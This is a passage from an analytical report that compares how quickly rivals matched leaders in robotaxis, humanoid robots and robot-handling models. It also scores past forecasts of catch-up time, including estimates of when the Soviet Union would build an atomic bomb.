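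These proportions are rough because the starting dates are approximate. Baidu's research effort was small in 2013, and Tesla was already selling driver assistance before it announced in 2016 that it would make its cars drive themselves. The table also omits every rival that never offered a public ride.

### Several cities and large fleets

Driverless service in a single district is a low bar, and the lag may differ for two higher ones: driverless public rides in three metropolitan areas, and a fleet of 2,500 taxis.

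| Standard | Waymo | First rival | First rival's lag | Tesla's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area | October 2020 | Cruise, February 2022 | 16 months | 63 months |
| Three areas | March 2024 | Cruise, December 2022 | none (15 months ahead) | at most 28 months |
| 2,500 taxis | by late 2025 | Pony.ai, by September 2026 | about 10 months | not yet reached |

By the second standard, Waymo was the follower. Cruise added Phoenix and Austin to San Francisco in December 2022, and Waymo opened its third area, Los Angeles, 15 months later. By then Cruise had taken all its driverless cars off the road after a serious accident. The number of cities is therefore a poor measure of dependable service, because a company can raise it by expanding before its cars are ready.

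The fleet figures come from the companies. Jacobs put Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 in late 2025, and Pony AI's stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) gives 2,768 at the end of September 2026. But a fleet can include cars that a company is still testing in a new city.

Rides are a better measure of a large service. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu reported as many without staff in the car that October. Rivals take about as long, six months, to match a language model. Baidu seems to have fallen further behind since then. Its taxi service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baidu (2026). Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles that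 quarter in California alone, nearly double its total there a year earlier. Waymo had therefore driven about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2025, and it also had cars in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Baidu's worldwide distance in 2026 was probably below Waymo's total a year earlier, which would put Baidu more than a year behind by this measure.

### The services in late 2026

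| Company | Fleet | Where | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | more than 4,000 | 15 American cities | more than 500,000 rides a week |
| Baidu | not in its latest results | 30 cities worldwide, including test cities | 21 million autonomous miles a quarter |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | mainly China; aiming for 20 cities by year-end | $17.8 million in quarterly taxi revenue |
| WeRide | more than 2,300 | China, the Middle East and Europe | 21 rides per car per day in China |
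| Tesla | 1,507 registered in Texas | seven cities without monitors, plus San Antonio | nearly 2 million unmonitored miles in total by September |
| Zoox | limited to 2,500 new vehicles a year | paid in Las Vegas; free elsewhere | more than half a million riders in total |

Waymo's weekly total comes from the Korean news site iNews24. Most of those rides are in California, where regulators recorded 1.53 million in September, or about 357,000 a week. Even Waymo, the leader, has a large service in only a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of its cars in each city. San Francisco had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each.

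Tesla has more cars registered in Texas than Waymo, but its fleet drives far fewer miles without monitors. By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which adds that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla's cars had driven just over 1 million miles without monitors by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026) and nearly 2 million by the end of that month (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*). The increase works out to about 250,000 miles a week, which some 250 cars could cover at Waymo's average of 1,000 miles per car a week. Waymo's fleet drives 2 million miles in about half a week.

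Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered robotaxis without safety monitors on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). These services are small and fairly easy to run. UA.News found only five registered taxis in Miami and 24 in Fort Worth, and reports that the service zones cover parts of cities and the routes mostly avoid highways.

WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that the company's taxi revenue passed 100 million yuan in a quarter for the first time, with over 90% of it from abroad. About 1,700 of its taxis are outside the Middle East, most of them presumably in China. If all of those had carried 21 rides a day, WeRide would have earned only about three yuan (45 US cents) on each of those rides. Either its Chinese fares are very low or many of the cars are not in regular service.

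### Recalls and stoppages

Even Waymo has suspended parts of its service for months. It stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and it suspended its San Antonio service for five months after cars got stuck on flooded roads. During the freeway pause, it provided about 9% fewer weekly rides in California in July and August than in June. In late 2025 it also recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses.

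California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that Waymo's driving was still improving. The company reported 201 collisions, including minor ones, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though its cars drove 18% further. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. Remote staff had to help a car about once every 200 miles, and that rate did not change. If dependable service means that a car never needs a person's advice, no company has achieved it, so rivals have nothing to match yet.

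Rivals have had similar trouble after driving far fewer miles. Zoox has recalled its software several times in two years. The latest recall, in July 2026, came after one of its cars had difficulty detecting heavy smoke at an emergency scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Tesla's network drove fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first.

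Pony.ai, one of the Chinese services, pays about 40% as much to insure one of its newest taxis as an operator pays to insure a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. This price is more persuasive than a company's safety claims because the insurer has its own money at stake, though it may partly reflect easier routes or lower speeds.

### The rivals that gave up

Four of Waymo's best-funded American rivals closed or sold their projects between 2020 and 2024. Together they had spent or raised more than $26 billion, compared with the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026. Waymo's total included $16 billion from investors and a $5 billion loan, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

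| Project | Years | Approximate cost | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | 2015–2020 | $2.5 billion | public rides with safety drivers |
| Argo AI (Ford and Volkswagen) | 2016–2022 | $3.6 billion raised | tests without drivers, for employees |
| Apple's car project | 2014–2024 | more than $10 billion | road tests with safety drivers |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 2013–2024 | more than $10 billion | driverless public service in several cities |

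Uber was losing money when it handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020, almost three years after its fatal crash. As part of the deal, Uber invested $400 million in Aurora. Argo AI had been running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin for five months when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Apple changed its plans repeatedly, scaling back from a fully self-driving car to a more ordinary one, then cancelled the project in February 2024 and moved some of the staff to generative AI.

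Cruise is the most informative case because it had already matched Waymo's first service. In October 2023 another driver's car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without drivers by then, too few to reveal many of the rare failures that matter most. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

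Leaving out companies that never offered a driverless public ride makes the lag look shorter. The median lag to a first such ride is about 4.4 years for the six rivals in the first table and Xpeng, which joined them in November 2026. Adding Uber, Argo and Apple, which never offered one, raises the median to about 5.1 years. Also counting Cruise as a failure, because its service did not last, raises it to 5.7 years. Including companies that are still trying would raise it further. Of the six American rivals, only Zoox and Tesla still run a driverless service, and each took about five years to match Waymo's first one.

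The resources hypothesis explains some of this, since in each case an owner decided to stop paying. But Apple could have afforded to continue for decades, and more than $10 billion did not keep Cruise in business. Pony.ai has managed with far less, with an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That division has other businesses, and Waymo has a larger fleet and higher American costs, but a thirtyfold difference makes it hard to argue that money alone determines who catches up.

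### Permits, suppliers and Chinese cities

Some of the delay came from regulation rather than from the driving itself. Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas for 11 months before it could charge for them, because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and American safety rules are written for cars that have both. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency gave it a two-year exemption from rules on features including windscreen wipers, mirrors and manual brakes (Motor1, *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*, 2026). Paid rides began on 10 August (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval*, 2026). Waymo avoided this problem by adding its equipment to existing car models.

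Permits do not explain Tesla's much longer lag. Tesla still lacks permits for a driverless service in California, but Texas did not require approval from its vehicle department until May 2026. Tesla could have removed the monitors from its Texas cars years earlier if it had judged the cars safe enough. Permits can also slow the leader. ChinaTalk reports that Waymo spends significant resources on separate agreements with American cities, which gives a later entrant some time to catch up.

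Chinese companies had more help from their governments. Some Chinese cities built pilot zones where junctions broadcast the timing of their traffic lights and roadside cameras cover what a car's own sensors cannot. The early zones also tended to be in quieter districts. These conditions could make a Chinese demonstration easier than an American one, but they are unlikely to be the only reason the service works, since the zone in Wuhan now covers the entire city, including its cyclists, scooters and jaywalkers. Chinese companies have also taken their cars abroad. WeRide has about 600 taxis in the Middle East, Baidu runs a driverless service in Dubai, and Pony.ai began driverless trials with invited passengers in Zagreb in September 2026.

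Later entrants also paid less for sensors. The spinning lidar on Google's early cars cost about $75,000, while the Chinese supplier Hesai announced in 2024 that it would sell a car lidar for under $200. The two are not equivalent, since a taxi needs several sensors, some with a longer range than a cheap unit has. Even so, the drop in price helped newcomers more than Waymo, which had already paid for several generations of hardware. Meta had a similar advantage when it replicated GPT-3 on newer chips.

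American export controls on advanced chips affect language models more than cars. ChinaTalk considers American and Chinese leverage more even in driverless cars. Chinese cars use Nvidia chips, and Waymo buys vehicles from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. The controls therefore contribute to Chinese developers' six-to-eight-month lag in language models but largely do not hold back their driverless cars. Without the controls, the difference between the two fields would probably be larger.

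The United States does protect its car market in another way, by banning Chinese self-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, so nobody can compare the leading American and Chinese services on American streets. London may provide the first direct comparison, since both Waymo and Baidu are testing there.

### From separate modules to one network

Companies have changed how they build driving software since Waymo's first service, and this change provides a partial test of the structure hypothesis. In the older, modular design, engineers develop perception, prediction, planning and control as separate programs. The perception program might detect a cyclist 12 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second. The prediction program then estimates where the cyclist will go, the planner chooses a path, and the controller steers.

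This design makes it easier for engineers to trace a fault to the program that caused it. But the planner receives only what the earlier programs pass on. If the cyclist glances over her shoulder before turning and the perception program has no category for a glance, the planner cannot react to it. Engineers also tune the planner to the typical errors of the current perception program, so a better perception program can make the car drive worse until they retune the planner.

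In an end-to-end design, one network takes in the sensor data and produces a path or steering commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, using software that compares its proposed path with the one the driver took. If the proposed path is half a metre too far left, the software adjusts the whole network to reduce the error, including the early layers that process the images. The network can learn to use glances if they help predict where good drivers steer, without anyone deciding in advance that glances matter.

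Imitation alone limits the network to situations people have recorded, so companies also train it in simulators. Pony.ai uses reinforcement learning in simulation to go beyond human driving data. Baidu's new simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu's real cars drive about 370,000 kilometres a day, so the simulator's main value must be in creating and repeating rare situations.

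End-to-end driving dates back to at least the late 1980s, when a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered with a small neural network, and Wayve has worked on it since 2017. In early 2024, Tesla became the first to give it to large numbers of customers for city streets, as driver assistance that a person must supervise. Xpeng announced its own version about two months later, in May, and Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, released one to customers that autumn. By September 2026, WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 copies of an end-to-end assistance system to carmakers.

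Hyundai has moved more slowly. It plans to put its own end-to-end system into production cars in the second half of 2029, and will use Nvidia's technology from 2028 until then. iNews24 cites a Korean research programme that rated the country's self-driving technology at 90.8% of the American level, although Korea is well behind in driverless operation. A technology rating is evidently a poor guide to how soon a country will have a driverless service.

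Xpeng used modular software when it released assisted driving on highways, 27 months after Tesla, and on city streets, 23 months after Tesla. It then followed Tesla to an end-to-end design in about two months. Copying should speed up like this if interactions between hand-tuned modules had been a major obstacle, but there are other possible reasons. By 2024 Xpeng had more experience and data, and researchers in Shanghai had published an influential end-to-end design the year before. Announcing the same kind of network also doesn't prove that Xpeng's car drives as well as Tesla's.

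The lag grew again when the two companies moved from supervised assistance to taxis without staff. Tesla removed the monitors from some cars about 22 months after releasing its end-to-end software. Xpeng took about 30 months from its announcement, reaching this stage ten months after Tesla. This agrees with the structure hypothesis, which predicts that single-network software will shorten lags for demonstrations more than for services. However, this is only one pair of companies, and Tesla had few cars without monitors at first.

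## How long rivals took to match robot walking and handling

Rivals now match robot running within about a year, and an open copy of the first general model for handling objects also appeared within a year. If the physical world itself were the obstacle, both abilities should take many years to copy.

### Backflips and cheap motors

The American company Boston Dynamics led in legged robots for more than a decade. Its four-legged BigDog of 2005 had a petrol engine and hydraulic joints, and it kept its balance when someone kicked it. Unitree, the main Chinese imitator of Boston Dynamics, matched two of the company's later demonstrations but took much longer to match one than the other.

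| Demonstration | Boston Dynamics | Unitree | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric four-legged robot | SpotMini, June 2016 | Laikago, October 2017 | 16 months |
| Humanoid backflip | Atlas, November 2017 | H1, March 2024 | 76 months |

These are loose matches, since Laikago had no arm and H1 is lighter than Atlas. The 76 months are also a poor measure of how long copying takes, because Unitree unveiled its first humanoid in August 2023, only seven months before the flip. Boston Dynamics took more than four years to reach the same point after unveiling Atlas. As with reusable rockets, most of the lag passed before the rival had a machine to test.

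By then the task had also become cheaper. The 2017 Atlas was powerful but expensive because it ran on hydraulics, with a pump forcing oil through valves to each joint. In 2019, MIT's Mini Cheetah became the first four-legged robot to do a backflip, using electric motors with low gear ratios. These motors give way slightly when a foot hits the ground, so the robot survives more falls, and the controller can estimate the force on the foot from the motor's current. Boston Dynamics sold Spot, the successor to SpotMini, for $74,500 in 2020. In 2021, Unitree offered the Go1, a smaller and less capable robot, from $2,700.

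Simulation removed much of the remaining work. Engineers used to write and tune the physical models that kept a robot upright. Now they can run thousands of copies of the robot in a physics program and train a neural network to control them. The network reads the joint angles and the body's tilt and sets a target for each joint many times a second. The program rewards the network for moving at the requested speed and penalises it for falling. It also varies the friction, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, so that the network can control a real robot that differs from the simulated one.

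In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used a single graphics processor to train a four-legged robot this way in under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. The finished network can be tiny; the one that controls the whole body of Agility's Digit has fewer than a million parameters, according to Jayaraj. A robot's joints interact strongly, but the training software tunes their control together, as it does the parameters of a language model.

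### The Beijing half-marathons

Two Beijing races held a year apart are a better measure than the videos, because the robots covered the same distance in public. In April 2025 the winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of the 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). In April 2026 a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. AP's *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) compares this time with the human record of about 57 minutes.

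The winner's average speed rose from about 8 to 25 kilometres an hour. Honor, which had not built the 2025 winner, matched and far surpassed that robot in at most 12 months. Honor's robots also took second and third place.

Honor's winning robot steered itself, but only about 40% of the robots in the 2026 race did, and people controlled the rest remotely. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but lost under the scoring rules. One entrant fell at the start and another hit a barrier. The race was a demanding demonstration, with more than ten types of terrain according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). It was still only a demonstration, because the organisers chose the course in advance and a breakdown did not interrupt anyone's production.

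### How a model moves a robot arm

A robot that handles objects has to recognise the right object as well as control its body. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the term and a simple recipe for such models.

The researchers started with a model that could already answer questions about pictures, and wrote each robot movement as eight whole numbers. One number indicates whether the task is finished, three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it rotates, and one sets how wide the gripper opens. The last seven numbers each have 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each value would cover about 0.4 millimetres.

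The model learns to predict these numbers the same way it predicts words. Software turns them into a movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and completed one to three cycles a second.

The movement examples came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed these examples with images and text from the web so that RT-2 would keep its general knowledge, then ran about 6,000 trials. On more than 200 familiar tasks, two versions of RT-2 succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, no better than Google's older RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, both versions succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

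RT-2 could infer that a rock would serve as a hammer, but it did badly at folding a towel, wiping with one, or picking things up by the handle. This was because training on web data had given it new concepts without any new movements.

### An open copy in eight months

In June 2024, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions released OpenVLA, an open model of the same kind. *OpenVLA* (2024) compares it with RT-2-X, an improved RT-2 that Google announced in October 2023 and kept closed.

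| Robot | Tasks | Trials per model | OpenVLA | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 17 | 170 | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Google's mobile robot | 12 | 60 | 85.0% | 78.3% |

OpenVLA at least matched RT-2-X on both robots with an eighth of the parameters, though the difference on Google's robot is within the margin of error. Replication therefore took eight months, or 11 counting from the original RT-2. Rivals took about as long to match language models of the time.

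Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 graphics processors, which would cost about $43,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The cost was this low because the team built on Meta's Llama 2 and published vision models, and used robot data that the Open X-Embodiment project had already pooled. OpenVLA was trained on nearly three times as many recorded episodes as RT-2-X.

The rivals, however, had some ties to the original developers. Google DeepMind was one of the institutions involved in OpenVLA, and Karl Pertsch worked on both RT-2 and OpenVLA, so he and others probably brought some tacit knowledge with them. OpenVLA also succeeded less than 90% of the time on most tasks, so the team had matched a demonstration that was far from a dependable service.

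Later teams have had even more to copy. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) first trained its model's robot skills on Open X-Embodiment alone, then added only public data, and released the code for both stages.

### The strongest systems of 2026

Newer models often generate a short stretch of smooth motion at once instead of choosing one of 256 values for each step. Physical Intelligence builds its models this way. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes about as well as the company's earlier specialised models.

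π0.7 also moved a skill from one body to another. The company had it fold laundry with two heavy industrial arms for which there were no examples of folding. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who had folded laundry with the original, smaller robot and were trying the heavy arms for the first time. If other developers can do the same, a rival with a different robot will have less new data to collect. There were limits, however. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot did only part of the task until a person coached it through each step.

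Generalist, another start-up, reports the highest reliability. *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, describes a model that succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as packing phones and folding boxes, compared with an average of 64% for GEN-0, its predecessor from five months earlier. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 both took about 34. π0 dates from October 2024, so Generalist matched its speed within about a year and then nearly tripled it.

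Generalist also filmed long runs without human help. Under the 3/r rule from the section on driving, packing 1,800 blocks in a row would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 600. The T-shirt run was only 86 shirts, so its limit is about one in 29. Both limits assume that the company did not pick its best runs. A machine that folded a box every 12.1 seconds with 99% success would spoil about three boxes an hour.

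Google DeepMind's results are more mixed. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the company's own success rates for its model of July 2026:

| Robot and task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two-armed robot with grippers, precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Humanoid, picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| Humanoid, picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
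| Humanoid, screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

The robot succeeds more than twice as often on one light-bulb task as on the other, even though both use the same hands on the same kind of object. The harder task, screwing a bulb in, requires lining it up with the socket first. A rival that matched Google on the easier task could still be far behind on the harder one, so judging a robot from one video is risky. In November, Google DeepMind followed with a version that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable yet.

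These figures come from different robots, objects and rules, so they can't show how many months one company trails another. *RoboArena* (2025) offers a better method, in which evaluators in different places run two models on the same type of robot, without knowing which is which, and judge which one did better. The first study covered 4,284 attempts. According to Jayaraj, Nvidia says its GR00T N2 ranks first there, but a ranking doesn't show how far behind the other models are in time, and the strongest closed models are hard for outsiders to test. The 2024 comparison of OpenVLA with RT-2-X therefore remains the clearest measurement of an open robot model against a closed one.

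Rivals can also solve newly set problems quickly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a round knob. Robots beat them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that it had solved a series of such tasks by training its latest model further.

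### How much data a rival needs

The OpenVLA team estimated that the largest robot-handling datasets of 2024 had between 100,000 and 1 million examples, while the language and vision models OpenVLA built on had probably learned from trillions of tokens. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg called the shortfall a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model.

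That is about 880 million hours. GEN-1's base model learned from a little over half a million hours of people handling objects, or less than 0.1% as much. A model doesn't learn the same amount from an hour of reading as from an hour of folding shirts, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Half a million hours is also more than the 300,000 hours that Bessemer Venture Partners estimated for the whole world, though the two figures may count different things. Generalist gathers most of its data with cheap devices that people wear while they work, and trains GEN-1's base model without any data from robots. If that approach works as well as the company reports, a shortage of robots no longer limits the amount of data available for training.

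How long a rival takes to catch up depends less on the gap between robot data and text data than on the gap between its own data and the leader's. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that the company was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, a rival would need 50 weeks to collect half a million hours. So the gap with text may hold back the whole field for decades but delay a well-funded follower by only about a year.

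Having less data may also hurt a follower less than it seems. Generalist found that a model's error in predicting the next movement, L, falls with the amount of training data, D, according to a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.2, a follower with half the leader's data would have an error about 15% higher, and one with a tenth of the data an error about 58% higher. However, a small error in predicted movement can make a robot drop a part, so the failure rate may differ by much more.

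### Understanding furniture without building it

Assembling furniture requires both understanding the instructions and carrying them out. Epoch AI has tested the understanding separately. Its *RIP classic benchmarks* traces the idea to a staff outing where employees laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, gave AI systems the manual, and asked in which step each piece first appeared.

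The later benchmark uses 60 photos from three builds. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. That is a normal lag for language models. Rivals therefore take no longer to match reasoning about physical things than reasoning about text, at least when the model only has to give an answer from a photo.

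The sample is so small that, if each photo counted as one right or wrong answer, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, equal to two months of progress at the observed rate. Videos also seem harder than photos. 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together* reports a study that tested people and two dozen AI systems, including GPT-5, on questions about assembly videos. People answered over 94% correctly, while the best AI system answered about 41% correctly.

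None of these tests measures physical handling. A model can identify where each screw goes and still fail to insert it, just as RT-2 could identify a towel but not fold it. A rival that copies the reasoning in seven months still has to copy the movement, which depends on the robot as well as the model.

### Where copying stops

A slow model can make a robot arm fail because the situation has changed by the time the arm moves, whereas a slow chatbot still gives the same answer. OpenVLA's developers saw this when they tried two methods of compressing the model to fit on a smaller graphics processor. With one method, success on eight tasks fell from 71% to 58%, although the model predicted recorded movements as accurately as before. It produced only 1.2 commands a second, too slow for a robot whose training data was based on five. The other method ran faster and kept success at 72%.

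Jayaraj describes similar problems between the model and the motors. Engineers often smooth a model's commands before sending them to the motors, but smoothing can cause a foot or tool to make contact too late. Developers can reduce such errors by giving the model measurements of friction, joint limits and each motor's response. These measurements go out of date as the robot's tools wear and its loads change.

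This gradual mismatch, which Jayaraj calls site drift, gives the developer with the most installed robots an advantage that rivals cannot remove with a download, because that developer has seen more of the ways a working line goes wrong. Its records are useful only if someone can match them to what happened, since a log may show steady progress while the robot is visibly dragging a part. The advantage is also limited because a fault on one line often doesn't recur on the next.

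Jayaraj works for a robot manufacturer, so he has reason to stress the value of hardware experience. The newer models also weaken part of his case. GEN-1 adapts to a task and a robot with an hour of data, and Google says Gemini Robotics 2 adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours of training. Fast adaptation makes a newcomer's first day at a customer's site much easier, but it helps less in the following months, when the camera has shifted and a technician has to find out why the gripper sometimes drops parts.

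### Robots in paid work

Generalist points out that industrial robots have been fast and reliable since the early 1960s, by repeating precise motions in tightly controlled surroundings. Many companies now sell such robots. Two four-legged robots, Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal, inspect industrial plants for paying customers. Inspection robots mostly have to walk, look and avoid obstacles, so they touch little besides the floor.

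More general robots still do little paid handling work. In June 2024, Agility's Digit began working under contract in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. By Agility's count, it had moved 100,000 plastic containers there by November 2025, or about 200 a day. That month, the start-up Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation. Both jobs involve a few kinds of object in a fairly orderly place.

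More companies moved toward practical use in 2026. In February, Physical Intelligence described partners using its models for practical work, and Jayaraj cites a Reuters report that Skild AI's model would run on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston. According to a research firm cited by AP, Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 robots in 2025. But shipments don't show how many of the robots do a job every day or how often a person has to step in.

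Replication time therefore depends more on whether rivals must match a demonstration or a dependable service than on whether the task involves text or the physical world. Rivals matched a running robot within a year and a handling model within eight months, both within the range for language models. Dependable physical service is not always hard to copy either, since many firms build good industrial arms for controlled factories. Reliable handling in surroundings that keep changing is difficult, and no developer yet offers it on a large enough scale for a rival to match, so its replication lag is still unknown.

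## How forecasts of replication time have fared

Between 1945 and 1949, American officials and scientists made many forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and almost all were wrong. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this was easier to forecast than AI, since it involved one rival and one technology that the United States had already built. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

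Forecasts about AI are harder to score, partly because people confuse three kinds of estimate. A catch-up forecast gives the date when a rival will match something the leader has already done. In mid-2026, for example, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated a straight line to the day when open-weight models would match closed ones. A first-achievement forecast gives the date of something nobody has yet done, such as the fully driverless taxi Ford promised in 2016. An estimate of the present gap gives only how far behind a rival is today, though readers often take it as a forecast.

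In the table, "too late" means that the event came before the forecast date, and "too early" means that it came after.

| Forecaster and date | Type | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Catch-up | A capable nation could reach the current American position in 3–4 years | Comparable Soviet reactor in June 1948 | None |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Catch-up | Soviet bomb in 6 years | August 1949 | 2 years too late |
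| Groves, November 1945 | Catch-up | Soviet bomb in 15–20 years | August 1949 | 11–16 years too late |
| Vandenberg, December 1945 | Catch-up | Soviet bomb in perhaps 2 years | August 1949 | 20 months too early |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | Catch-up | Soviet bomb in 5 years | August 1949 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA, August 1949 | Catch-up | Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost 4 years too late |
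| AI researchers, 2016 | First achievement | Robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022 | Not clearly achieved by late 2026 | More than 4 years too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | First achievement | Two-legged robot outruns the fastest people over 5 km by about 2028 | Faster pace in April 2026 | About 2 years too late |
| Ford, August 2016 | First achievement | Taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Project closed in 2022 | Never achieved |
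| General Motors, November 2017 | First achievement | Driverless taxi service in 2019 | February 2022 | 2 years too early |
| Brooks, January 2018 | First achievement | City taxi service with free choice of stops no earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, by June 2024 | At least 7 years too late |
| Musk, April 2019 | First achievement | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First rides without monitors in January 2026 | At least 5 years too early |
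| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | Catch-up | 70% chance that a developer sharing its models stays within a year of the frontier for five years | 14 months for GPT-4, under a year since | 2 months at first, none since |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | Present gap | China 2–3 years behind | Chinese model matched that month's GPT-4o in 7 months | 17–29 months too long |
| Musk, July 2025 | Catch-up | Robotaxis for half the American population by the end of 2025 | Seven cities without monitors by November 2026 | At least 11 months too early |
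| Xpeng, November 2025 | Catch-up | Robotaxi trials in 2026 | Passenger rides in November 2026 | None |
| Amodei, May 2026 | Present gap | China 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities | Tests found 4–7 months on cyber tasks | Low end about right |
| Dborin, mid-2026 | Catch-up | No gap on 3 December 2026 | Gap of several months | Too early |

Seven of these 18 forecasts were clearly too late and seven too early, so there is no tendency in either direction. The sample is small and selected. Five rows concern a single Soviet test, and most of the others were included because they are famous, often for being wrong. Many well-known claims are missing because they had no date. The table can therefore suggest explanations for errors, but it can't show how common each kind of error is.

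### The Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different estimates in three months of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. According to Gordin, Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Russians would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Russians would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and more likely 20.

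The September estimate was the best of the three because Groves made it depend on how much effort the Soviets put in. He predicted that a major effort would produce a bomb in 1950, a year after the actual date, if the scientific and industrial work could overlap. By November he had mostly stopped considering that Stalin might order such an effort. He judged that the ruined Soviet economy could not support a nuclear industry under normal conditions, but Stalin was able to put the bomb ahead of the needs of a poor population and take factories from Eastern Europe.

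The September 1945 *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to 20 years without American help, a range too wide to plan around. The Soviets tested one about four weeks before the four-year mark. In April 1945, before anyone had tested a bomb, Stimson had written only that no other nation could reach the American position for "some years" (*Memorandum discussed with the President*). Truman himself thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks.

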